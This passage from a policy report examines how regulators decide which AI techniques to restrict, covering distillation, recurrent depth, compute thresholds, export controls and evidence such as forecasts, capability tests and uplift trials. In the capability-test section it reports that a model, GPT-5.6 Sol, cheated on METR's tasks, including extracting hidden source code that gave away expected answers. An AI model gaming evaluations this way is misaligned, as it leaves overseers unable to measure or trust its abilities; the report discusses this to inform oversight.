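Attackers sometimes have the advantage over defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this was true for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer. The argument that early restriction hurts defenders is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology.

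### Substitutes that are no safer

Banning a technique reduces risk only if what developers do instead is safer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to stop Chinese developers from using their models for distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This is a useful test of the effects of restricting a technique, although the companies are enforcing the restriction themselves.

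Safeguards against distillation seem to have had some effect. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributed the delay partly to these safeguards. That month Z.AI instead released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, and claimed that a new design let it match models roughly three to four times its size. Moonshot also credits architectural changes for the improvements in Kimi K3 and denies that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

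This does not prove that pressure on one technique caused the move to another, and the performance claims come from the companies themselves. But if developers respond this way, a crackdown on distillation will encourage the experiments with architecture that raise the worry about unreadable reasoning.

A ban on recurrent depth could have a similar result, because a developer could instead build a model with more layers, which would also do more computation before it wrote anything. If the substitute were just as dangerous, the avoidable loss in the earlier calculation would fall to zero. If it were slower or more expensive, the ban might still delay the danger for a while.

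### Rules that suit large firms

Strict rules can be easier for large companies to follow than for open-source projects. ICLE argues that advice to protect a model's weights from theft assumes one company keeps them in one place. An open-source project, whose contributors share code and weights freely, can't follow that advice without ceasing to be open. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a market with few models is less secure, because a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

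Some large companies seem to want rules that would hurt their competitors. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which are cheaper than their own. OpenAI had also signed a public letter against regulating open-weight models. Many of the other signatories also had something to gain. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to such models.

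Large companies also resist rules that would burden them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Lobbying is therefore weak evidence of whether a rule is good, and it matters more whom the rule would affect. A ban on recurrent depth would first affect the few companies that train the largest models, while a licensing system for it would favour companies that can afford lawyers.

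### Research that moves abroad or into secrecy

Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that overly strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. Companies move when they can. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot has looked for more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to The Business Times.

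However, Moonshot was looking for chips rather than looser regulation. The European Union had more of the transparency and reporting rules that Casper and colleagues recommend than the United States did. Renting a data centre in another country is also much easier than moving a research team there. The evidence shows that restrictions on computing power lead companies to look for it elsewhere, but gives weaker support to the idea that banning a technique would drive researchers abroad.

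Secrecy is a more plausible danger because a developer can hide an architecture without relocating. The public learned about Astra's reported design from an anonymous source even though no law restricted it, and a ban would give developers a much stronger reason to keep quiet. People on both sides of the debate share this concern. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) warns that it would be dangerous if AI systems improved rapidly in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of extremely rapid AI progress. A ban would at least need to protect employees who report violations.

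### The marginal-risk test

Many people who want to delay regulation would accept restricting a technology if it added to the harm people can already do with existing tools. This added harm is called the technology's marginal risk.

In a hypothetical example, 10 out of every 1,000 people who try to make a certain poison succeed using a search engine and a textbook, and 12 succeed using a new AI model. The new model's marginal risk is the difference, 2 in 1,000. If people can already download an older model with which 11 succeed, the marginal risk is only 1 in 1,000.

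The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used this approach to decide whether the government should restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. ICLE lists the agency's three conditions for counting a risk:

- An open model must pose a different amount of risk from a closed one.
- The risk must be greater than the risk from other AI models or from technologies that don't use AI.
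- The risk must come from future models and go beyond what models already released can do.

Investigators could use the same comparisons for a technique, testing a model that has it against the same model without it, then against a search engine, and then against the models people can already get. Regulators most need this test for an architecture such as recurrent depth, but that is also where it is most expensive, because investigators would have to train a second model.

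The test can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose ten models are released in turn, each helping 1 more person in 1,000 make the poison than the model before it. No release has a marginal risk above 1 in 1,000, but the number who succeed has doubled from 10 to 20 in 1,000. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with what people could do in some fixed year.

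### What NTIA decided, and what happened next

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for advice on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024 with its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor current open models closely but not restrict them.

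NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits. Officials would then measure how long open models took to catch up with closed ones, and set thresholds for action. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access. NTIA admitted that this plan had a serious problem, because the government might get the evidence only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. Late evidence is a bigger risk with published weights than with a technique that its developer can switch off.

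President Trump has since revoked Biden's order, but his administration has kept to the part of the advice against restricting open models in general. In July 2026, the White House was reportedly considering bans on particular Chinese models. By mid-October there was still no blanket ban, though *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps such as procurement bans.

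The government has done less well at collecting evidence. In August 2026, the White House told leading AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The government can still download and test an open model, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

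The administration has done the opposite with closed models. After the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that testing had become compulsory in practice, and that the government was in effect licensing new models. The administration has therefore limited closed models, which their developers can withdraw, more tightly than open models, which nobody can withdraw. One possible justification is that the best closed models are more capable.

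### Competition with China

Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. A month earlier, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times.

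The argument is that if the United States bans a technique and China does not, Chinese developers gain an advantage and the technique spreads anyway. This is a strong argument against one country banning a technique that makes models much more capable. It is much weaker against banning a technique with a small benefit, and it hardly applies to requiring companies to tell the government which techniques they use. Cairncross's objection also applies mainly to detailed technical rules, since a simple disclosure requirement would not go out of date in two days.

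Chinese companies may also face restrictions. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. The draft covers models that meet thresholds such as 10²⁶ computing operations or two trillion parameters (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Exporters had to start registering at once, before the rules were final (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). This shows that Beijing will restrict its own companies when it sees a reason to. But export controls do not stop anyone in China from developing a technology, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would give up a useful technique.

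The United States is also slowing its competitor. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to a source in The Business Times. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay American developers by less than that. However, Moonshot's figure is one company's worst-case estimate. Washington will consider licences case by case, and an analyst told VOA that other Chinese developers depend less on overseas data centres.

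One reply to Bessent is that a rule could apply to everyone. Axios reports that many of the AI researchers and executives who want to slow down are asking for this because they don't think one company can safely slow down alone. An agreement with China would be difficult to check, though, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but can't see from the outside how many times a model passes data through its layers.

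The other reply is to keep the rule narrow. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, though not on weights that developers have already published. A rule on a technique might apply only to the largest models and exempt research, so a country would give up little by adopting it first.

### What would show each side to be wrong?

Under his own test, Thierer would have to accept a restriction once there is a concrete, near-term threat. ICLE would prefer to wait until regulators have observed harm, but would accept the marginal-risk test as second best. If careful comparisons showed that a technique let many more people carry out a serious attack than existing tools do, ICLE would have much less reason to object to a narrow rule.

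Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting tools for finding software flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attackers and defenders changes. A lasting rise in successful attacks, even though defenders had the same tools, would therefore be evidence against their view. They also accept a broader test in Asterisk, agreeing that their view will have failed if, within a decade, developers build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best human workers can do remotely. They have also acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which is a step toward recursive self-improvement but well short of it.

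*AI 2027* also makes forecasts that could prove wrong. Three of its writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI of this kind when the joint article appeared. If such AI doesn't exist by the late 2030s, the case for quickly restricting the techniques that might lead to it will look much weaker.

Supporters of a ban on a technique shouldn't need to wait long to find out whether they are wrong. For example, researchers could train two otherwise similar models, one with recurrent depth and one without. If they found that people could do no more harm with the first and could monitor it just as well, there would be little reason left to ban recurrent depth.

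## How do regulators choose which techniques to restrict?

Few laws single out a particular way of building AI systems. The clearest case is a US export control from 2020 on software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. Later rules in the United States and the European Union mostly use a broader criterion, the amount of compute that went into a model, to decide which developers must report to the government or take extra precautions. Officials did not point to anyone who had misused the technique in any of these cases.

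### Software that learns to read satellite images

On 6 January 2020, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export some software that learns to find objects in satellite photographs to any country except Canada. The software trains a deep convolutional neural network, which is good at recognising images. An analyst can mark a few aircraft by hand, for example, and the software learns to find the rest in thousands of photographs. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a law firm's briefing, calls the requirement the first dual-use export control explicitly on a kind of AI software.

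The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule covered software specially designed to train such a network on geospatial images or on point clouds (sets of measured points, such as a laser scan of the ground), but only if the software did all four of these things:

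- It had a graphical interface in which the user picked out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples for the network.
- It adjusted the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network to detect the object.
- It used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its "rotational pattern".

The bureau cited no misuse. It gave only its standard grounds for this type of control, that the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justified the control. Akin Gump noted that the bureau never explained which security problem was so urgent. Officials may have had classified reasons, but nobody outside the government could check them.

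It isn't clear why the bureau chose these four features. According to Akin Gump, officials usually discover such items when a company asks how to classify a product. The features are so specific that this seems likely here too, in which case the bureau restricted this software partly because someone happened to ask about it.

A rule written around one product is easy to avoid. This rule would not have applied to a company that replaced the graphical interface with typed commands, even if its software found aircraft just as well. The rule covered the software but not the knowledge needed to write it. However, a company needed a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees in the United States, even those who had written it.

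Other parts of the rule were so vague that they might have covered far more than the bureau intended. Akin Gump couldn't tell whether "geospatial" included laser sensors on cars, cameras farmers use to monitor crops, or ordinary security cameras. It also wondered whether most image-recognition programs match rotational patterns.

The control would end after a year unless the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it, which it could normally do only twice and only while asking other countries to adopt the same control. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. According to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 it had too little time to discuss the proposal.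 The bureau therefore extended the control to 6 January 2023.

It seems to have lapsed on that date. Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official list of such items, still gave January 2023 as the end date. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a June 2026 copy of the list, shows no later extension.

### A lower threshold for biological models

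President Biden's executive order of October 2023, quoted in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the letters of DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a figure that makes these numbers easier to picture. One Nvidia A100, a chip that developers have often used for AI training, can perform about 1.9×10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The thresholds therefore correspond to:

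10²³ ÷ (1.9×10²⁰) ≈ 530 chips for a week

10²⁶ ÷ (1.9×10²⁰) ≈ 530,000 chips for a week, or about 10,000 chips for a year

Chips rarely run at full speed, so a developer would need more of them, but many more organisations can still afford the smaller run.

The concern about biological models was based on what people could do with them rather than on actual misuse. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people could use such models to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous genetic sequence slightly so that it no longer matched a list of prohibited sequences.

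*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a worrying experiment. In 2021, two researchers altered MegaSyn, a drug-design program that normally penalises toxic molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The experiment showed that a person could get dangerous designs very easily, although they would still have had to make the chemicals.

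However, the biological threshold would probably not have covered MegaSyn. The program designs drug molecules, so it is not the kind of genetic model the order described. The threshold also applies only to models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and a program small enough to run on an old laptop is unlikely to have come anywhere near that. A single A100 GPU would need more than ten years to perform that many operations.

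Biden's order did not explain the choice of 10²³. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would help limit the risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, shows the rule was still only a proposal that November. Trump revoked the order two months later, so it remains unknown whether 10²³ was a sensible threshold.

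### Europe's threshold and the one-third guideline

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. This limit is a tenth of the general American threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking.

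The Commission explained its threshold of 10²⁵ operations by saying it would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It had no evidence that models become dangerous at that level. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, acknowledge that the risk from any given amount of compute is highly uncertain.

The threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

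- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- what the model takes in and produces, for example text or images
- its test results and abilities, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be large if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it, and its number of registered users

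Of the items on this list, autonomy and access to tools are the closest to techniques. A regulator could use them to cover a small model that developers have turned into a powerful agent.

Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, compute used for fine-tuning and other enhancements counts as well as compute used for pre-training. Heim and Koessler think this is a mistake because the known relationship between compute and performance is based on pre-training, and because many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes keeping a total impractical. They also argued that fine-tuning adds little compute, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, but post-training runs have grown since.

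Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

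Suppose the original model took 3×10²⁵ operations to train. A company that modifies it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the model to reason for longer with 20% of the original compute would use 6×10²⁴ operations, so the company would have no new duties. Yet Epoch AI estimates that this technique may improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A company that used 1.1×10²⁵ operations to improve the model's Icelandic would become a provider.

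The guideline is therefore a poor test of whether a technique makes a model more dangerous. It is better at sparing small companies heavy paperwork, and the original model's developer still has duties. But even the largest fine-tuning run that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 used less than half the compute needed to cross the threshold.

### Distillation, where complaints came first

Governments have treated distillation differently, because companies were already complaining about it. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges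 with its models.

In April 2026, the White House's science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with American developers and to look for ways to hold the groups accountable. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to identify and sanction foreign developers that copy closed American models.

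The distillation proposals target foreign companies that copy a closed model without permission. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they would remain free to do so. Officials could draw this distinction because the complaints described how the copying worked, including the use of fake accounts. A regulator who acts before any abuse has to guess what will distinguish abusers from other users, and may end up restricting the whole technique.

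However, the companies that complained compete with the companies they accused, so their complaints are not neutral evidence. The main harm they described was to American companies and the American lead in AI. Officials who wait for complaints will probably hear first about techniques that hurt large companies, because those companies keep records and can afford lobbyists, while nobody has a similar reason to complain about recurrent depth.

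### The legal test for emerging technologies

In section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that need export controls. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* sets out what officials must do:

- They must find that the technology is "essential to the national security of the United States" and not already on the main lists of critical technologies.
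- They must take into account how far other countries have developed it, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad.
- They must give the public a chance to comment.

The State Department must then propose the control to other countries. If those countries have not adopted it after three years, the United States can decide whether to continue alone.

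The Export Control Reform Act covers emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security," even if nobody has misused them. This standard tests a technology's importance more than its danger, since a technology can be essential simply because the American military depends on it. The Act also does not define "emerging" or "foundational," as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* points out.

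The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* lists four things that officials assess for technologies identified under section 1758: how mature the technology is, whether the United States leads in it, its supply chain, and whether it is available abroad. These help officials judge whether a control would work and what it would cost, but not how much harm someone could do with the technology.

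The bureau was slow to use the law. In November 2018, it asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including AI and machine learning. A congressional commission on China later criticised the Commerce Department for not drawing up the lists that the law required, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. Congress had expected American officials to choose a technology first and then persuade other countries to follow, but the four technologies that the bureau added under section 1758 in August 2022 came from decisions the Wassenaar countries had already made (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

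### Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions

Anderljung and Hazell start from misuse instead of national importance. They divide misuse into three stages: someone gets the ability to do harm, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. A government can step in at any stage. For phishing emails, it could limit access to the model, help email companies filter the messages, or prosecute the sender.

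They generally prefer the later stages, because by then people know more about what the user was trying to do. A request for ways to break into a network might come from a criminal or from the security consultant whom the network's owner has hired. In their view, restricting a capability is more likely to be justified under three conditions:

- Measures at the other stages are not effective enough.
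- The potential harm is large.
- There is a targeted way to restrict the capability, with little effect on legitimate uses.

They weigh these three considerations together and don't require a restriction to meet all of them in full. They expect limits on access to "algorithmic insights" to be a blunt measure, since the term would cover many techniques, but think such limits may sometimes be worthwhile. They suggest that governments might order inventors to keep a patent secret in extreme cases.

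They also give a formula for comparing the harm that a restriction prevents with the benefits it costs. It multiplies two ratios:

Value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Anderljung and Hazell describe the inverse of this targetedness ratio in their text, but in their equation, as here, a higher number is better.

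In an example with invented numbers, a program that designs molecules has 10,000 legitimate uses, each worth 1 unit, and 10 misuses, each doing 500 units of harm. The value ratio is (10 ÷ 10,000) × 500 = 0.5. If a filter completely blocks 80% of the misuses and 4% of the legitimate uses, the targetedness ratio is 80 ÷ 4 = 20. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.5 × 20 = 10, which is the 4,000 units of harm the filter prevents divided by the 400 units of benefit it removes.

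A ban on the program would stop all uses, so its targetedness ratio would be 1. It would prevent 5,000 units of harm but eliminate 10,000 units of benefit, for a score of 0.5. Banning a technique usually affects good and bad users alike in this way, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is very large. If there were only one misuse but it did 50,000 units of harm, the ban would score 5.

Before anyone has misused a technique, regulators can only forecast how many misuses there would be and how much harm they would do. They can still use the formula to compare two ways of restricting the same technique, because the value ratio is the same for both. In the example, the filter scores 20 times as high as the ban whatever the forecast.

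### How two of the rules compare with the tests

The table applies both sets of criteria to the geospatial control and the biological threshold. Neither had to meet the tests in section 1758, because the bureau did not issue the geospatial control under that section and the biological threshold was not an export control. Those tests are still a useful standard because Congress wrote them for new technologies.

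| Test | Geospatial software (2020) | Biological threshold (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1758: essential to national security | Officials claimed only a possible advantage | Plausible, but no reason given for 10²³ |
| Section 1758: effects at home and abroad | No published analysis | Mostly irrelevant, since it did not limit exports |
| Section 1758: public comment | Only after the rule took effect | Only on the later proposal |
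| Anderljung and Hazell: other measures not enough | Plausible, but officials did not argue it | Partly met |
| Anderljung and Hazell: large potential harm | Unclear | Met |
| Anderljung and Hazell: targeted | Narrow in some ways, vague in others | Light burden, but misses small models |

The rule departed from section 1758 most in how quickly it took effect. Section 1758 would have required the bureau to hear from the public first, and Akin Gump suspected that the bureau used its older power to restrict geospatial software because it wanted an immediate control. The bureau invited comments for two months after the rule took effect. By 2022 it was describing the control as consistent with section 1758, although it had skipped the earlier consultation, which might have clarified the rule's vague terms.

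An urgent threat might justify this. If the bureau had announced a proposal and waited, companies could have sent the software abroad in the meantime. But the bureau was then responsible for saying at least roughly what the threat was.

The geospatial control is easier to justify on the grounds that other measures were not enough. If a foreign army uses the software to choose targets, the United States can't send its officers to prison or easily undo the damage. Anderljung and Hazell use similar reasoning to explain American controls on exports of AI chips to China. But the geospatial control was less well targeted, because it required a licence for exports to close allies such as Britain as well as to rivals.

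For biological models, regulators could also step in when someone orders the chemicals or DNA that a model has designed. Anderljung and Hazell think that screening orders for chemical synthesis would probably do more to prevent the misuse of toxin-designing programs than limits on the programs themselves. The same argument applies to screening DNA orders. But if a model can disguise a dangerous sequence, as CSET warned, screening becomes less reliable, and regulators have more reason to watch the models as well.

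The biological threshold also required only reports, so it would have placed little burden on legitimate researchers but stopped nobody by itself. A very light rule can therefore look well targeted even if it prevents almost no harm. The threshold's value would have depended on whether officials read the reports and acted on them.

### Do regulators choose what is dangerous or what is easy to measure?

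Compute thresholds are good evidence that regulators choose what is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler say that risk estimates and tests of a model's abilities would better indicate how dangerous a model is. They still recommend compute as the first filter because a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it.

According to CNAS (2023), a security think tank, Biden's executive order defined the models of concern by what they could do, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But nobody could reliably tell which models met that definition, so the order used compute as a substitute in its interim reporting requirement.

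Danger also appears to influence which techniques regulators restrict. Biological models had a threshold of 10²³ rather than 10²⁶, and ease of measurement can't explain the difference, since both thresholds are equally easy to measure. The smaller size of most biological models may be part of the reason, but officials set no special threshold for small models of music or the weather. The geospatial control was not easy to measure, because many of its terms were unclear. Compute is not a purely arbitrary choice either, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

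Regulators probably decide what to worry about by considering how dangerous it is, then base the rule on something they can measure. This approach is easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a ban. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, but generally shouldn't determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that regulators should concentrate on dangerous abilities that were previously impossible or limited to a few well-resourced groups. A system that helped untrained people build biological weapons would qualify, but more convincing fake videos would not, because they worsen an existing problem. Frazier admits that some cases are ambiguous. For example, AI can infer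 from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, which might be a new threat to privacy or just a more efficient version of an old one.

His test would help a regulator decide which kinds of misuse to worry about most. But his test, section 1758, and Anderljung and Hazell's conditions would all give little reason to restrict recurrent depth, because the main worry about that design is unreadable reasoning, not new abilities or misuse. Lawmakers who want to restrict it would need a test of how well people can monitor a model.

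## What do regulators go by when there is no misuse to point to?

Regulators who want to act before there are any victims have to rely on weaker signals than European lawmakers had in May 2026, when they agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. Those lawmakers could point to victims because Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had already produced nude images of people without their consent, according to Channels TV's *EU Strikes Deal To Ban Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026).

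The table ranks six kinds of signal from weakest to strongest, by how close each comes to real harm. A near miss is stronger than a forecast, for example, because it has already happened. But stronger signals tend to be harder to get without a developer's help. Anyone can make a forecast, but outsiders often learn about a near miss only if the company involved tells them.

| Signal | What it measures | How it fails | Who controls it |
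|---|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasts | What informed people expect | Experts err in both directions | Whoever picks the experts and the questions |
| Compute and other proxies | Something that tends to go with danger | A new technique can break the link | Developers, though chip owners can check |
| Capability tests | What a model can do on set tasks | Models cheat, or the tasks are too easy | Testers, if the developer gives them access |
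| Uplift trials | How much a model helps people | They are small, slow and soon out of date | Researchers and their funders |
| Developers' disclosures | What a company knows about its own systems | Companies leave things out or don't know them | Developers |
| Near misses | What a system did in a real setting | Many causes act at once | Usually the developer, sometimes the victim |

### Expert forecasts

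The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In late 2025, it asked them how well the best AI model would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

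The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. Earlier models had solved three between them, although none had solved more than one. The jump in what AI could do was therefore smaller than the jump in scores.

Still, other forecasts were also too low. In 2022, the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict various risks. By mid-2025, 38 of their short-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasts for 2025 were better. The median was about right on most of the tests covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters because hacking is one of the main things regulators worry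 about.

Experts may underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and still overestimate the danger it poses in the world, so regulators may be wrong to simply assume that AI will improve faster than experts expect. Before the laboratory trial described below, forecasters overestimated how much a language model would help beginners. They expected 27% of beginners with a model to succeed and 12% of those without one, but the actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

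Forecasts also change quickly. Experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A law based on the first survey would have been out of date within nine months. Outside experts also can't make forecasts about a technique that its developer keeps secret.

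### Compute and other proxies

Fine-tuning is only one way a developer can build a very capable model below a training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists three others, taken from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model into a larger one, or use much more compute than usual when the model answers questions. This extra compute adds nothing to training compute, and *Beyond Training* found that none of the threshold rules it reviewed attaches a duty to it.

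Regulators will not know how much a new technique weakens the link between compute and ability until someone tests it. The same caution applies to newer proxies, such as opaque serial depth, which estimates how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

### Capability tests

In June 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

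GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR (2026) scored the cheating:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
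| Left out of the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. A law restricting models with a time horizon above 40 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under the second and third methods but not the first.

No way of scoring the cheating is obviously correct. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every attempt as a failure may understate its capability. Counting the attempts as successes may overstate it, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. But finding the hidden answer takes some hacking skill, which a regulator would also want to know about.

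METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Because the strongest evidence had failed, METR had to rely on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on something close to a forecast, based on the long-term trend in AI progress.

Testers also need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its unedited chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

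Governments can have even less access. By May 2026, the European Commission had met Anthropic several times about its Mythos model, which Anthropic feared would help hackers, but the Commission still had no access to it. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that this could change once the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

A regulator also has to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it might help someone make a biological weapon. All three added safeguards as a precaution, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Acting on an inconclusive test seems reasonable for safeguards, which let most users keep using the model, but it would be a poor rule for bans, because no test can completely rule out misuse.

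### Uplift trials

A model can pass a difficult biology exam and still be little help to someone doing lab work. An uplift trial therefore tests people instead of models, comparing those who have an AI system with those who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

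Four people with a language model (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without one (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

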